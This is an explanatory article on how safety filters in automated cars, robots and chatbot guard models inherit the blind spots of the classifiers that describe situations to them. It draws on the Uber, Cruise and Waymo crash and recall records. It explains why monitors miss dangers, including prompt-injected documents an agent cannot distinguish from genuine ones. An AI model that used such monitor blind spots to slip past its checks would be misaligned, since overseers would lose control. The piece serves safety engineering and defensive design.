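# Safety filters that inherit the blind spots of the classifiers feeding them

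## What is a safety filter, and what does it take on trust?

A safety filter is a component that checks what an automated system is about to do or say, and blocks, changes or replaces it if it looks dangerous. Self-driving cars, drones, robots and chatbots all use them. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists several names for them, including safety kernels, safety bags, checkers and guardian agents. People who build chatbots mostly call them guardrails.

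A safety filter usually checks a proposed action against labels that other components have assigned to the situation. It seldom works from raw camera images or the full context of a conversation, so if the labels are wrong, even a sound filter can pass a harmful action.

### One decision in a car

Take a car driving itself down a city street at 50 kilometres an hour, with a cyclist about to cross in front of it. Several components handle the situation in turn, many times a second:

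1. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) return raw readings.
2. A perception system turns the readings into labelled objects: a cyclist, 15 metres ahead, coming from the right.
3. A prediction component extends each object's path. The cyclist will be in the car's lane within a second.
4. A planner proposes an action, in this case holding the current speed.
5. The safety filter calculates that another moment at this speed would leave too little room to stop, and replaces the proposal with hard braking.
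6. The brakes carry out the command.

The perception system in this example is an upstream classifier, a component that labels the situation before the filter does its check. The description is everything the filter receives about the situation (labels, positions, predicted paths, confidence scores). A misdescription is a description that differs from the real situation in a way that matters for safety.

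Commercial systems follow roughly this order. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driverless taxis in which one large model fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and their attributes, predicts what other road users will do, and generates a path for the car. A separate onboard layer then validates the path. It checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws as a "hard backstop", according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Validation is only partly separate, because the model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which carmakers can build on, pairs an end-to-end AI system with a second, safety-certified system that has its own perception and planning.

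### One decision in a chatbot

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. The typed text takes the place of the sensor readings. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the text first goes to a guard model, a classifier or language model that screens the inputs, outputs or actions of another AI system. The guard returns a safe or unsafe verdict, with scores for different categories of harm. The surrounding application decides what to do with that verdict before the main language model receives the question.

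There is hardly a separate prediction step here, because the label already includes any guess about what the person will do with the answer. If the application lets the question through, the main model drafts a reply, which is the proposed action, and a second screen may check the draft before the user receives it. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls on AI agents, describes toolkits that moderate both input and output in this way. It also describes guards for agents, which take actions as well as write text. One of these guards, ShieldAgent, extracts rules from policy documents and checks sequences of actions against them.

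Companies also combine these components. OpenAI, for example, counters the abuse of its models in cyberattacks by training the models to refuse, placing classifiers around them, and running offline detection.

The step that enforces the verdict can be very blunt. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, a 2026 paper on guard models, calls the usual version a hard gate. The user gets the model's answer if the label is "safe" and a fixed response if it is "harmful". A car's filter at least applies some physics to the description it receives, but a hard gate adds almost nothing to the label, so the label determines the outcome. The paper proposes instead to put the label and an explanation in front of the user's question and let the model answer with that warning in view.

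### The monitor and the intervention

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a robotics paper, defines a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors a system while it runs and modifies the system's intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. Later work has taken up this definition. A filter has a monitor, which determines whether the proposed action is too risky, and an intervention, which adjusts or overrides the action if it is. Both usually draw on a fallback, a safe course of action kept in reserve, such as braking to a stop.

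The monitor has to look ahead, because an accident can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. One family of filters handles this by simulating a single step of the proposed action, followed by the fallback, and allowing the action if the simulation ends safely. The car may hold its speed if the simulation shows that it could do so for another tenth of a second, then brake hard, and still stop short of the cyclist. Otherwise it brakes now, which the previous check already showed would work. Provided the car starts from a safe position and the simulation is accurate, it can always stop safely.

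Interventions are often cruder than monitors. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that researchers have given interventions relatively little attention, and that most existing filters either leave an action alone or override it.

The same parts can describe a filter on conversation. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical dialogue in which a chatbot's advice could lead someone to put the wrong kind of bowl in a microwave. A filter would amend the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl. This is much more targeted than a refusal, but the filter has to predict what the person will do after reading the reply, which it can't calculate from the laws of physics.

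### Why engineers want a simple filter

Engineers increasingly use controllers that learn their behaviour from data, but it is hard to show that they are safe. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) give two main reasons in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*. The inner workings of a learned controller are partly opaque, which hinders a mathematical proof. Testing is not enough either, because a street or a building site produces more situations than anyone can list, and the rare ones matter most. The paper cites estimates that showing that automated driving is acceptably safe by testing alone would take hundreds of millions of miles.

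A filter can avoid this problem by leaving the learned controller in charge and intervening only when it must, so the proof has to cover only the filter and its fallback. In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues call this a classic solution. They say a monitor whose only job is to prevent accidents can be much smaller and simpler than the main system, and engineers can verify it even when they can't verify the main system. Ferreira and colleagues likewise treat simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors.

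In the framework of Hsu and colleagues, one team can design the filter without knowing the robot's task, and another can improve the robot's performance without solving safety again each time.

This argument is strongest when the filter is a small rule based on known physics. But Waymo describes its validation layer as AI-based, and a guard model is a learned classifier about as opaque as the system it screens. Such filters may still be useful, but nobody can verify them the way engineers verify a braking rule.

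### What the filter has to take as given

A braking rule is easy to compute from the car's speed and each object's position and direction of travel. In some settings, a sensor can supply these inputs almost directly. Ferreira and colleagues describe an industrial robot platform that must not hit people. Its working rule compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects, whether the obstacle is a person or a crate.

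Street driving rarely allows anything so direct. Picking out pedestrians in camera images takes a learned model, and according to the same survey, traditional monitors often assume that the model's output is reliable. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the methods they review similarly assume reliable access to an accurate estimate of everything relevant.

Without that assumption, the guarantee no longer holds. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) considers a filter that was designed for exact knowledge of the system's state but runs on estimates. By the time the filter engages, the system may already be in a state from which the filter can no longer guarantee safety. A fixed extra margin would compensate, but it would make the system needlessly cautious wherever the estimates are good.

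In automated cars, Guajardo and colleagues argue, the inputs fail more often than the calculations. A car usually fails because it misses an obstacle or misreads the lane markings, not because planning or control gets its stopping distance wrong. They cite a study of nearly 160,000 disengagements, occasions when an automated driving system stopped driving and a human took over, which attributed 21% directly to perception errors. Guajardo and colleagues count another 53% as indirectly related and conclude that perception may influence about three quarters of the total. The higher figure is best treated as an upper limit because it includes planning and control failures to which perception only contributed. Disengagements are also much less serious events than crashes. As a remedy, Guajardo and colleagues propose making the controller supply checkable evidence for its reading of the scene.

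A screen on a chatbot's output needs different facts, which are harder to get. It has to determine what the text means, and often who asked for it and why. *HaloGuard 1.0* has a category for prompts that touch on dangerous topics but may be legitimate, depending on the user's intent, the context and the framing. The question about household cleaners belongs in this category because a worried parent and a poisoner could type the same words.

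OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-5 partly because sorting users into good and bad intent works poorly in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer can be harmless while a detailed one gives real help to an attacker. The company instead trained the model to keep its output safe. That removes some of the guesswork about motives, but something still has to determine how much detail is too much. A screen that receives one message at a time also lacks relevant facts, such as the broader context and the user's age. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra refers to severe cases where the risk comes from that context and no single request is explicitly harmful, and to different limits for users under 18.

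### Misses, false alarms and blind spots

A filter can err by letting a dangerous case through (a miss) or by blocking or flagging a harmless one (a false alarm). Avoiding one kind of error is easy, but avoiding both is hard. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) points out that a guard can avoid every miss by blocking all outputs, or every false alarm by passing them all. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype cars that stopped trying to merge into moderately busy highway traffic and took the off-ramp instead.

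A blind spot is a kind of situation that a component gets wrong systematically, whereas ordinary errors happen by chance. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector that is trained on summer images and is then used on people in winter clothes. Other examples are an overturned truck, and a dog on the road when the detector has no category for dogs. The table illustrates the winter case with invented numbers for 10,000 checks by a car's filter.

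| Situation | Cases | Filter intervenes | Filter lets through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous, pedestrian in summer clothes | 90 | 89 | 1 (miss) |
| Dangerous, pedestrian in winter clothes | 10 | 6 | 4 (misses) |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 99 (false alarms) | 9,801 |

The filter misses 5% of dangerous cases overall, but 40% of those involving people in winter clothes. An average hides this difference as long as the difficult situation is rare in the test data. Hsu and colleagues warn that a system can fail systematically in certain unlikely conditions and still pass as "statistically safe". The filter also raises false alarms in 1% of harmless cases, and harmless cases are so common that these false alarms make up just over half of all interventions.

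Engineers can trade misses against false alarms by moving the threshold at which the filter reacts. That may do little for a blind spot, because neural networks can assign wrong labels with high confidence, and those labels will clear almost any threshold.

### The description, the rule and the intervention

According to *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), a filter needs fresh estimates of the situation, valid constraints, and corrective actions that are feasible in the time left. When a filter fails to prevent harm, the fault can lie in any of these three.

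The intervention fails when the filter detects the danger correctly but responds too late or in a way that causes harm. A legged robot that stops in mid-stride, for example, may fall over. In the chatbot case, a refusal could leave the worried parent without the warning they needed.

The rule fails when the filter has an accurate description and still reaches the wrong verdict. A rule that checks only whether a robot is inside its permitted area will pass a robot that is moving too fast to stop at the edge. A content policy may not cover a new kind of harm.

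The description fails when it does not match the world, as when a robot arm closes on the spot where a cup stood a moment ago. This fault is the hardest of the three to find by testing the filter on its own. Engineers can feed a filter thousands of made-up situations and confirm that it applies its rule and intervenes properly, but they write the descriptions themselves, so the descriptions are always right. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem in robots that check their plans against formal rules. The check can be exact even when the robot has matched the rule's terms to the wrong things in the room, so they argue that any claim about the robot's safety has to account for those errors.

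## How can a filter work as designed and still let a dangerous action through?

A safety filter evaluates an action using only the description it receives. If two situations produce the same description, the filter must either allow the action in both or block it in both, even if the action is harmless in one and deadly in the other.

### Two situations with one description

Let D(s) be the description that the upstream components produce in situation s. The filter judges an action a using only D(s), so if D(s₁) = D(s₂), it gives the same verdict on a in both situations. Suppose that a is safe in s₁ and dangerous in s₂. If the filter allows a, it misses the danger in s₂, and if it blocks a, it raises a false alarm in s₁. Its designers can choose which error it makes, but they can't avoid both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian,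 2026) proves this for robots whose filters work from a learned summary of camera images.

If a filter can't tell a safe situation from a dangerous one, blocking the action at random doesn't help. A filter that blocks with probability p raises a false alarm with probability p in the safe situation and misses the danger with probability 1 − p in the dangerous one, so the two error rates always add up to one. Memory helps only if the filter's earlier inputs differed between the two situations. Control engineers have long worked with this limit. In *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2015), two sequences of events that look alike to a supervising controller lead to the same control actions.

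The limit applies to text as well. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on screening the actions of AI agents, describes "twin" actions that look alike but need opposite verdicts. In one pair, an agent reads a secret using the same command whether the purpose is legitimate or malicious. *Conflux* (2026) describes an agent that reads a document whose wording is identical whether it was written by someone the agent works for or by an attacker. A defence that uses only the text and the user's request must make the same decision in both cases. A record of who wrote the document would distinguish them, but a rule that uses only such records fails on other pairs, where both actions are permitted but only one does what the user asked.

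Mootz and colleagues also measured the effect in a simulation. A planner pushes a ball through a small maze where the position of a block varies. The planner's model condenses camera images and the ball's motion into 192 numbers, which the filter works from. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and the same push. The push is safe in one scene but causes a collision in the other, because the block is in a different place. The filter treated both scenes the same in every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in the other 116.

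They had calibrated this filter to let through about 2% of all dangerous actions, and it did. But it let through 15% of the dangers that the block caused. The overall figure hides this blind spot, as it did with the pedestrians in winter clothes.

The block was visible in the images, but the model's summary did not retain it. In other cases the sensors barely register the decisive fact. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a filter meant to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter failed 85% of the time with only a colour camera, but succeeded in all 20 trials when an infrared camera was added. A simple classifier working from the colour images still reached 87% accuracy at telling safe wax from overheated wax. Its score dropped to 63%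 when the two conditions counted equally, and guessing would score 50% on that measure.

### A braking example

Consider a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², so its stopping distance is:

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 10 + 28.6 = 38.6 metres

The filter compares this distance with the reported gap to each object in the car's lane. If every gap is longer, the filter lets the car hold its speed; otherwise, it applies full braking. Now a parked van pulls out and stalls across the lane, 36 metres ahead.

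If perception reports 36 metres, the filter brakes at once. The car can't quite stop in time, but it hits the van at 6 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

If perception overstates the distance by 3 metres, the filter receives a reading of 39 metres and lets the car hold its speed. A tenth of a second later the car is 2 metres closer, the reading is 37 metres, and the filter brakes. The impact speed is now 8 m/s. If the sensor is never more than 3 metres out, engineers can add a margin by requiring a gap of 41.6 metres, and the filter will brake at the first check again.

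Finally, suppose perception reports the distance correctly but still labels the van as parked outside the lane. The filter checks only objects in the lane, so it never compares the 36 metres with anything. Unless the label changes in time, the car hits the van at full speed. A margin of 3 or even 30 metres makes no difference, because the filter never makes the comparison that the margin would tighten.

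The filter followed its rule correctly each time.

### Errors that a margin can cover

The range error is bounded. The true gap is at most 3 metres shorter than the reading, so engineers can work out the worst situation that fits the description and make the filter safe for it. Hsu and colleagues describe filters that do this formally. Such a filter keeps a set of possible states instead of a single estimate, and allows an action only if the fallback would still work from every state in the set.

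The guarantee then depends on the true state being in the set. For example, Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot exploring unmapped surroundings stays safe if it can always stop within the space that its perception has marked as free. The proof assumes that perception never marks occupied space as free. The mislabelled van breaks an assumption of this kind. According to *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), earlier safety architectures for automated vehicles could allow for uncertainty in position and speed, but did not directly address gross errors such as failing to detect an obstacle.

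How large would a margin have to be? Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, work this out for filters that run on a learned summary of the state. They give each state x a safety score h(x), which is negative if the state is unsafe. They then take all the reachable states that share one summary z, choose one of them as a reference (x_z), and measure how far the score can fall below it:

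D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over those states

No margin is large enough if D(z) is infinite. If D(z) has a finite upper limit, a margin of that size covers what the summary leaves out, but the filter needs extra margin for its own prediction errors.

The paper's example of the infinite case has only two variables. The filter receives x₁, but the safety score, h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂, also depends on a hidden x₂, where ℓ is a positive constant. Two runs begin with x₁ = 0. In one, x₂ starts at zero and stays there, so h stays at 1. In the other, x₂ starts slightly above zero and grows exponentially, so h falls without limit. The filter receives x₁ = 0 throughout both runs. A monitor that compares predicted readings with actual ones would not help, because the prediction of x₁ is perfect. But if the effect of x₂ levels off, so that it can never lower the score by more than ℓ, a margin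 of ℓ is enough, even though x₂ is still hidden and still grows.

A wrong label in traffic rarely requires an infinite margin, but the margin can still be too large to be practical. To cover the mislabelled van, the filter would have to treat every parked vehicle as if it stood in the car's path, and the car would hardly move on a residential street. Covering the range error requires only 3 metres of extra distance.

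### How descriptions go wrong

The table sorts misdescriptions into seven kinds, with an invented example of each for a vehicle and for a conversation or agent.

| Misdescription | Car or robot | Chatbot or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object missed | No entry for a pedestrian in the dark | No entry for the text inside an attached image |
| Wrong class | A pedestrian carries the label "mailbox" | Working malware carries the label "course material" |
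| Wrong severity score | The reported closing speed is too low | A serious threat scores 0.4 when the threshold is 0.5 |
| Wrong event type | A van pulling out appears as a van parking | A threat appears as an insult |
| Wrong intent | The predicted path has a child waiting at the kerb | An attacker's request appears as security research |
| Lost history | A cyclist drops off the list while behind a bus | The screen receives the tenth message without the first nine |
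| Out-of-date description | Positions are 0.15 seconds old | A permission still appears valid after its withdrawal |

Missed objects are a particular problem because many rules treat anything the description leaves out as safe. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a rover that maintains a lunar outpost, where some actions, such as removing a module from a powered unit, are irreversible. One rule used this default, allowing an action unless the rover knew that a precondition was false. Even when every sensor reading was correct, this rule led to a hazardous action in about 7% of trials. The researchers replayed 2,033 trials in which the rover took a hazardous action under this rule. In 1,405 of them, the rover had never checked the precondition that turned out to be false, and in 616 it had checked without getting a clear result. A false entry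 in the rover's records caused the hazardous action in only 12.

The alternative was to allow an irreversible action only if the rover had confirmed every precondition. With correct sensor readings, this rule allowed no hazardous actions in 21,000 trials, even when all the inventory records were false. The protection still depends on the sensors. When 5% of readings were wrong, 2 trials in 1,000 contained a hazardous action, and when 10% were wrong, 4 in 1,000 did. These rates are low because a wrong reading does harm only if it concerns a precondition of an irreversible action.

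A misclassification matters only if the filter's rule uses the class. Bansal and colleagues show that a car can avoid collisions by knowing which space is occupied, without knowing what occupies it. A filter built on that principle would brake for the pedestrian labelled as a mailbox, whereas one that predicts movement by class would assume that the pedestrian will stay still.

Unlike a distance sensor's reading, a classifier's severity score usually has no known error limit, so lowering the threshold slightly doesn't guarantee safety.

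The input often doesn't show what the user intends, as in the question about household cleaners. OpenAI's *trusted access for cyber* gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning to break in. OpenAI is responding with a pilot scheme that gives trusted defenders priority access to its most capable models, which adds information about the user that isn't in the request.

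Some errors show up only when outputs are compared over time. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) includes scenarios in which the detection of a crossing pedestrian flickers on and off. Each time the detection drops out, the filter may lose the track that would have shown where the pedestrian was heading.

Delay can have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues warn that perception arriving too late can invalidate a physical safety guarantee. At 20 m/s, a reading that is 0.15 seconds old overstates the gap to a stationary object by 3 metres, the same range error as in the braking example. If the filter is given the reading's age, it can correct for this, but it can't correct an old label in the same way, because the van may have pulled out since then.

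The danger of a perception error depends on where it occurs, so a simple count of errors is a poor measure of risk. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception in automated driving, points out that missing a vehicle close to the car may be hazardous, while missing one far away may not matter. It therefore groups errors into patterns, such as all objects missed within 20 metres.

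### Why the planner and the filter fail together

A competent planner proposes actions that are safe according to the perception system's description of the scene. If the planner makes a mistake of its own, such as cutting a corner too close to a cyclist, the filter can still block the action because the cyclist is in the description. But if perception misses the cyclist, the planner may propose a path that leaves them no room, and the filter won't block it because it relies on the same faulty description.

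*Task-Aware Risk Estimation* illustrates this with a car whose perception has missed a moving vehicle. The calculated risk is low because the only other vehicle in the perceived scene is stationary and giving way. When the missing vehicle is added, the risk rises because the car is on a collision course with it. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about ordinary safety scores such as time to collision, which on their own measure a plan only against the objects that perception has detected.

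Detecting an obstacle that isn't there is usually less dangerous than missing a real one. The planner slows down or the filter brakes unnecessarily, though hard braking in traffic has its own risks. So most perception errors that lead to unsafe proposals make a situation look safer than it is, and those same errors keep the filter from intervening.

A filter can miss the same danger as the planner it checks even if they share only part of a perception system. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that planners, monitors and recovery mechanisms may share sensors, internal representations or clocks, and that any of these can make them fail together. It adds that a representation can be good enough for the task and still omit information that a safety rule needs.

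A filter that receives a wrong description of the situation can still prevent some dangerous actions by being cautious in general. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, the planner without a filter ran the ball into the block in 11% of episodes. Adding a filter that could not register the block's position reduced this to 3%. The filter did this by braking so often that the ball reached its goal in only 39% of the episodes where that was possible, down from 72%.

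### A risk calculation

How much does a shared error add to the overall risk? The following figures are invented. Suppose that perception is wrong in a way that matters once in 10,000 decisions. The planner proposes an unsafe action once in 1,000 decisions when perception is right, and once in 2 when it is wrong. The filter misses 1% of unsafe actions when the description is good and all of them when it is bad. Over 100 million decisions, this gives:

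| Description | Decisions | Unsafe proposals | Let through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good | 99,990,000 | 99,990 | 1,000 |
| Bad | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 104,990 | 6,000 |

The system carries out an unsafe action in 6 of every 100,000 decisions. Perception is wrong in 10 of those 100,000 decisions, and those 10 account for 5 of the 6 unsafe actions.

Engineers who tested the components separately would arrive at a much lower figure. The planner proposes something unsafe about 1.05 times in 1,000 decisions. To test the filter, they might insert unsafe actions at random moments and count how many get through. Almost all of those moments would have a good description, so the measured miss rate would be 1.01%. Multiplying the two rates gives about 1 unsafe action in 100,000 decisions, and the true figure is nearly six times as high. The test goes wrong because real unsafe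 proposals do not come at random moments. They cluster where the description is bad. (Why such rates can't simply be multiplied is a more general question, which has its own section below.)

The example also shows that halving perception errors would reduce the risk more than perfecting the filter. A filter that made no mistakes on good descriptions would reduce the risk only from 6 to 5 in 100,000. Halving perception errors would reduce it to 3.5 in 100,000.

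These conclusions depend heavily on how often a perception error leads to an unsafe proposal. If that happened once in 100 cases instead of once in 2, the total risk would be about 1.1 in 100,000, and the shared error would account for only one-eleventh of it. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which models how perception errors turn into failures of the whole vehicle, noted that researchers had not sufficiently studied the link between perception errors and collisions.

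## What have crashes and recalls of automated vehicles shown?

Crash investigators can sometimes use a car's moment-by-moment software records to trace how a perception error led to a collision. The record of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is especially detailed.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, with a human operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h), the same speed as in the braking example above.

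The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's data from Uber. This table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
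| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it didn't place her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

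The system predicted each object's path by combining its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, with a goal based on its label. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to follow that lane. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the history. With no past movement to extrapolate, it predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the new label then held for a moment, the system used the goal and predicted movement along the lane. Neither prediction allowed for the woman's movement across the lanes.

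The system assigned no goal to objects it labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict their path from their measured speed, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking.

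The data included the woman's positions as she went from the middle of the left-turn lanes to the right-hand lane, where the car was, in less than six seconds. Taken together, those positions showed that she was crossing the road. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes.

### What the braking layer got wrong by itself

Uber's emergency routine served as a safety filter, meant to override the planned motion if an object's predicted path led to a collision. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the description of the object did not meet that condition.

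The car was, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, about 48 metres from the point of impact when the system began predicting that the "bicycle" would follow the left lane. Uber limited both the braking, to 7 m/s², and how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any delay before the brakes responded. If the prediction had been correct at that moment, braking within those limits could have prevented the crash.

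By the time the system recognised the emergency, only about 22 metres were left, and the car could no longer stop within its limits. It could still have slowed down, but Uber's design prevented that in two ways:

- The routine first held back any planned braking for one second, while the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.
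- After that second, the routine would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown. It would not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

The car struck the woman at 39 mph. If it had braked at a full 7 m/s² from the instant it detected the emergency, the impact speed would have been roughly 17 mph. But Uber limited how quickly braking force could build up, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, and the car would still have been going 30 mph or more at impact.

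These faults were in the rule and the intervention, so better labels would not have fixed them. Uber later removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and let braking build up four times as fast. It told the NTSB that the changes had not led to more false alarms. But by then Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

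### The two checks with their own view of the road

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Uber fixed both problems after the crash and left the Volvo systems on.

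The other check was the operator, who had been looking down towards her mobile phone and looked up about a second before impact. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identified her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The agency found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also faulted Uber for not managing the known limitations of its system, including its inability to classify the pedestrian correctly and predict her path.

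So the wrong labels were one of several failures. But the operator and the Volvo systems had something in common that Uber's emergency routine lacked, because neither depended on Uber's labels. One was switched off and the other was looking away, which left only the check that shared the planner's description. (Whether separate braking channels are a good remedy is the subject of a later section.)

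Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new version labelled the woman correctly about 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. The new version contained many changes, so the replay does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history.

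### San Francisco, 2023

In Tempe, a wrong description kept a safety function from acting. In San Francisco five years later, a wrong description set one off.

On 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still ran over her, then stopped. It then started moving again to pull over while she was trapped underneath.

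Cruise's cars had a collision detection subsystem that detected crashes and selected the car's response. As a safety measure, the car would pull out of the traffic lane in many cases, but in others it would stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), in the crash that led to the recall, the subsystem misclassified the impact as a lateral collision and made the car pull over. The recall covered 950 copies of the software. Cruise stated that with the updated version the car would have remained stationary.

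In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence from two reports Cruise had commissioned, one from a law firm and one from technical experts. The front bumper touched the pedestrian first, at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). The car stopped 1.78 seconds later and started moving again after one-twentieth of a second. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

The subsystem got the impact wrong because its diagnosis relied on how the car had been tracking nearby objects just before the collision, and that tracking was poor. The car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, but only intermittently after the Nissan struck her. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. By then she was so close that the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, but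 the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. An error in the car's map also contributed to its decision to move.

The first collision also involved a perception problem. The pedestrian entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and braking at once would have avoided contact. The car sent its braking command about half a second later, because it had detected occupied space ahead, although it had not identified a pedestrian there. Bansal and colleagues recommend this approach of avoiding whatever takes up space, regardless of its label, but in San Francisco it triggered braking too late to prevent the collision.

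The car also stopped dragging the pedestrian because of a signal that did not depend on recognising her. Her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin. The software detected a problem with the car's motion and stopped the car, still without detecting that someone was underneath. Without that stop, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Remote staff could have supplied the missing information. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could tell from the video and sound that it had hit someone, but the car did not wait for them. Koopman argues that no automated car should move after hitting what is presumed to be a person until someone has checked where everyone is, including under the car. This rule would have prevented the dragging even with the wrong impact label, because it does not depend on which side of the car was hit.

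### Waymo's recalls

When a company finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. For driverless taxis, the repair is usually a software update. Companies write these reports themselves, and the reports are much shorter than those from crash investigations. Waymo's reports describe several ways a car can misread a scene.

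In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, partly in the Waymo car's lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were minor. *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024) reports that the software could wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle. The second collision suggests a blind spot, since two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same unusual object.

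In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that had to coincide:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
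3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score in the filing, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. If so, the car's software had detected the pole but estimated that hitting it would do little harm. The map could have compensated for the low score, but it had a gap there. Waymo corrected both the software and the map.

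The school-bus recall of December 2025 shows how an upstream change can make a rule fail even when the rule itself stays the same. Waymo's cars were supposed to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. In some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus, the software then classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

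Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The feature for staying out of the way already existed, but Waymo reported that the problem appeared only with the new predictions, so a test of the feature with the old predictions would have found nothing wrong. Waymo changed the rule so that the car no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over waiting for the bus. This fix should hold even if the prediction is wrong again.

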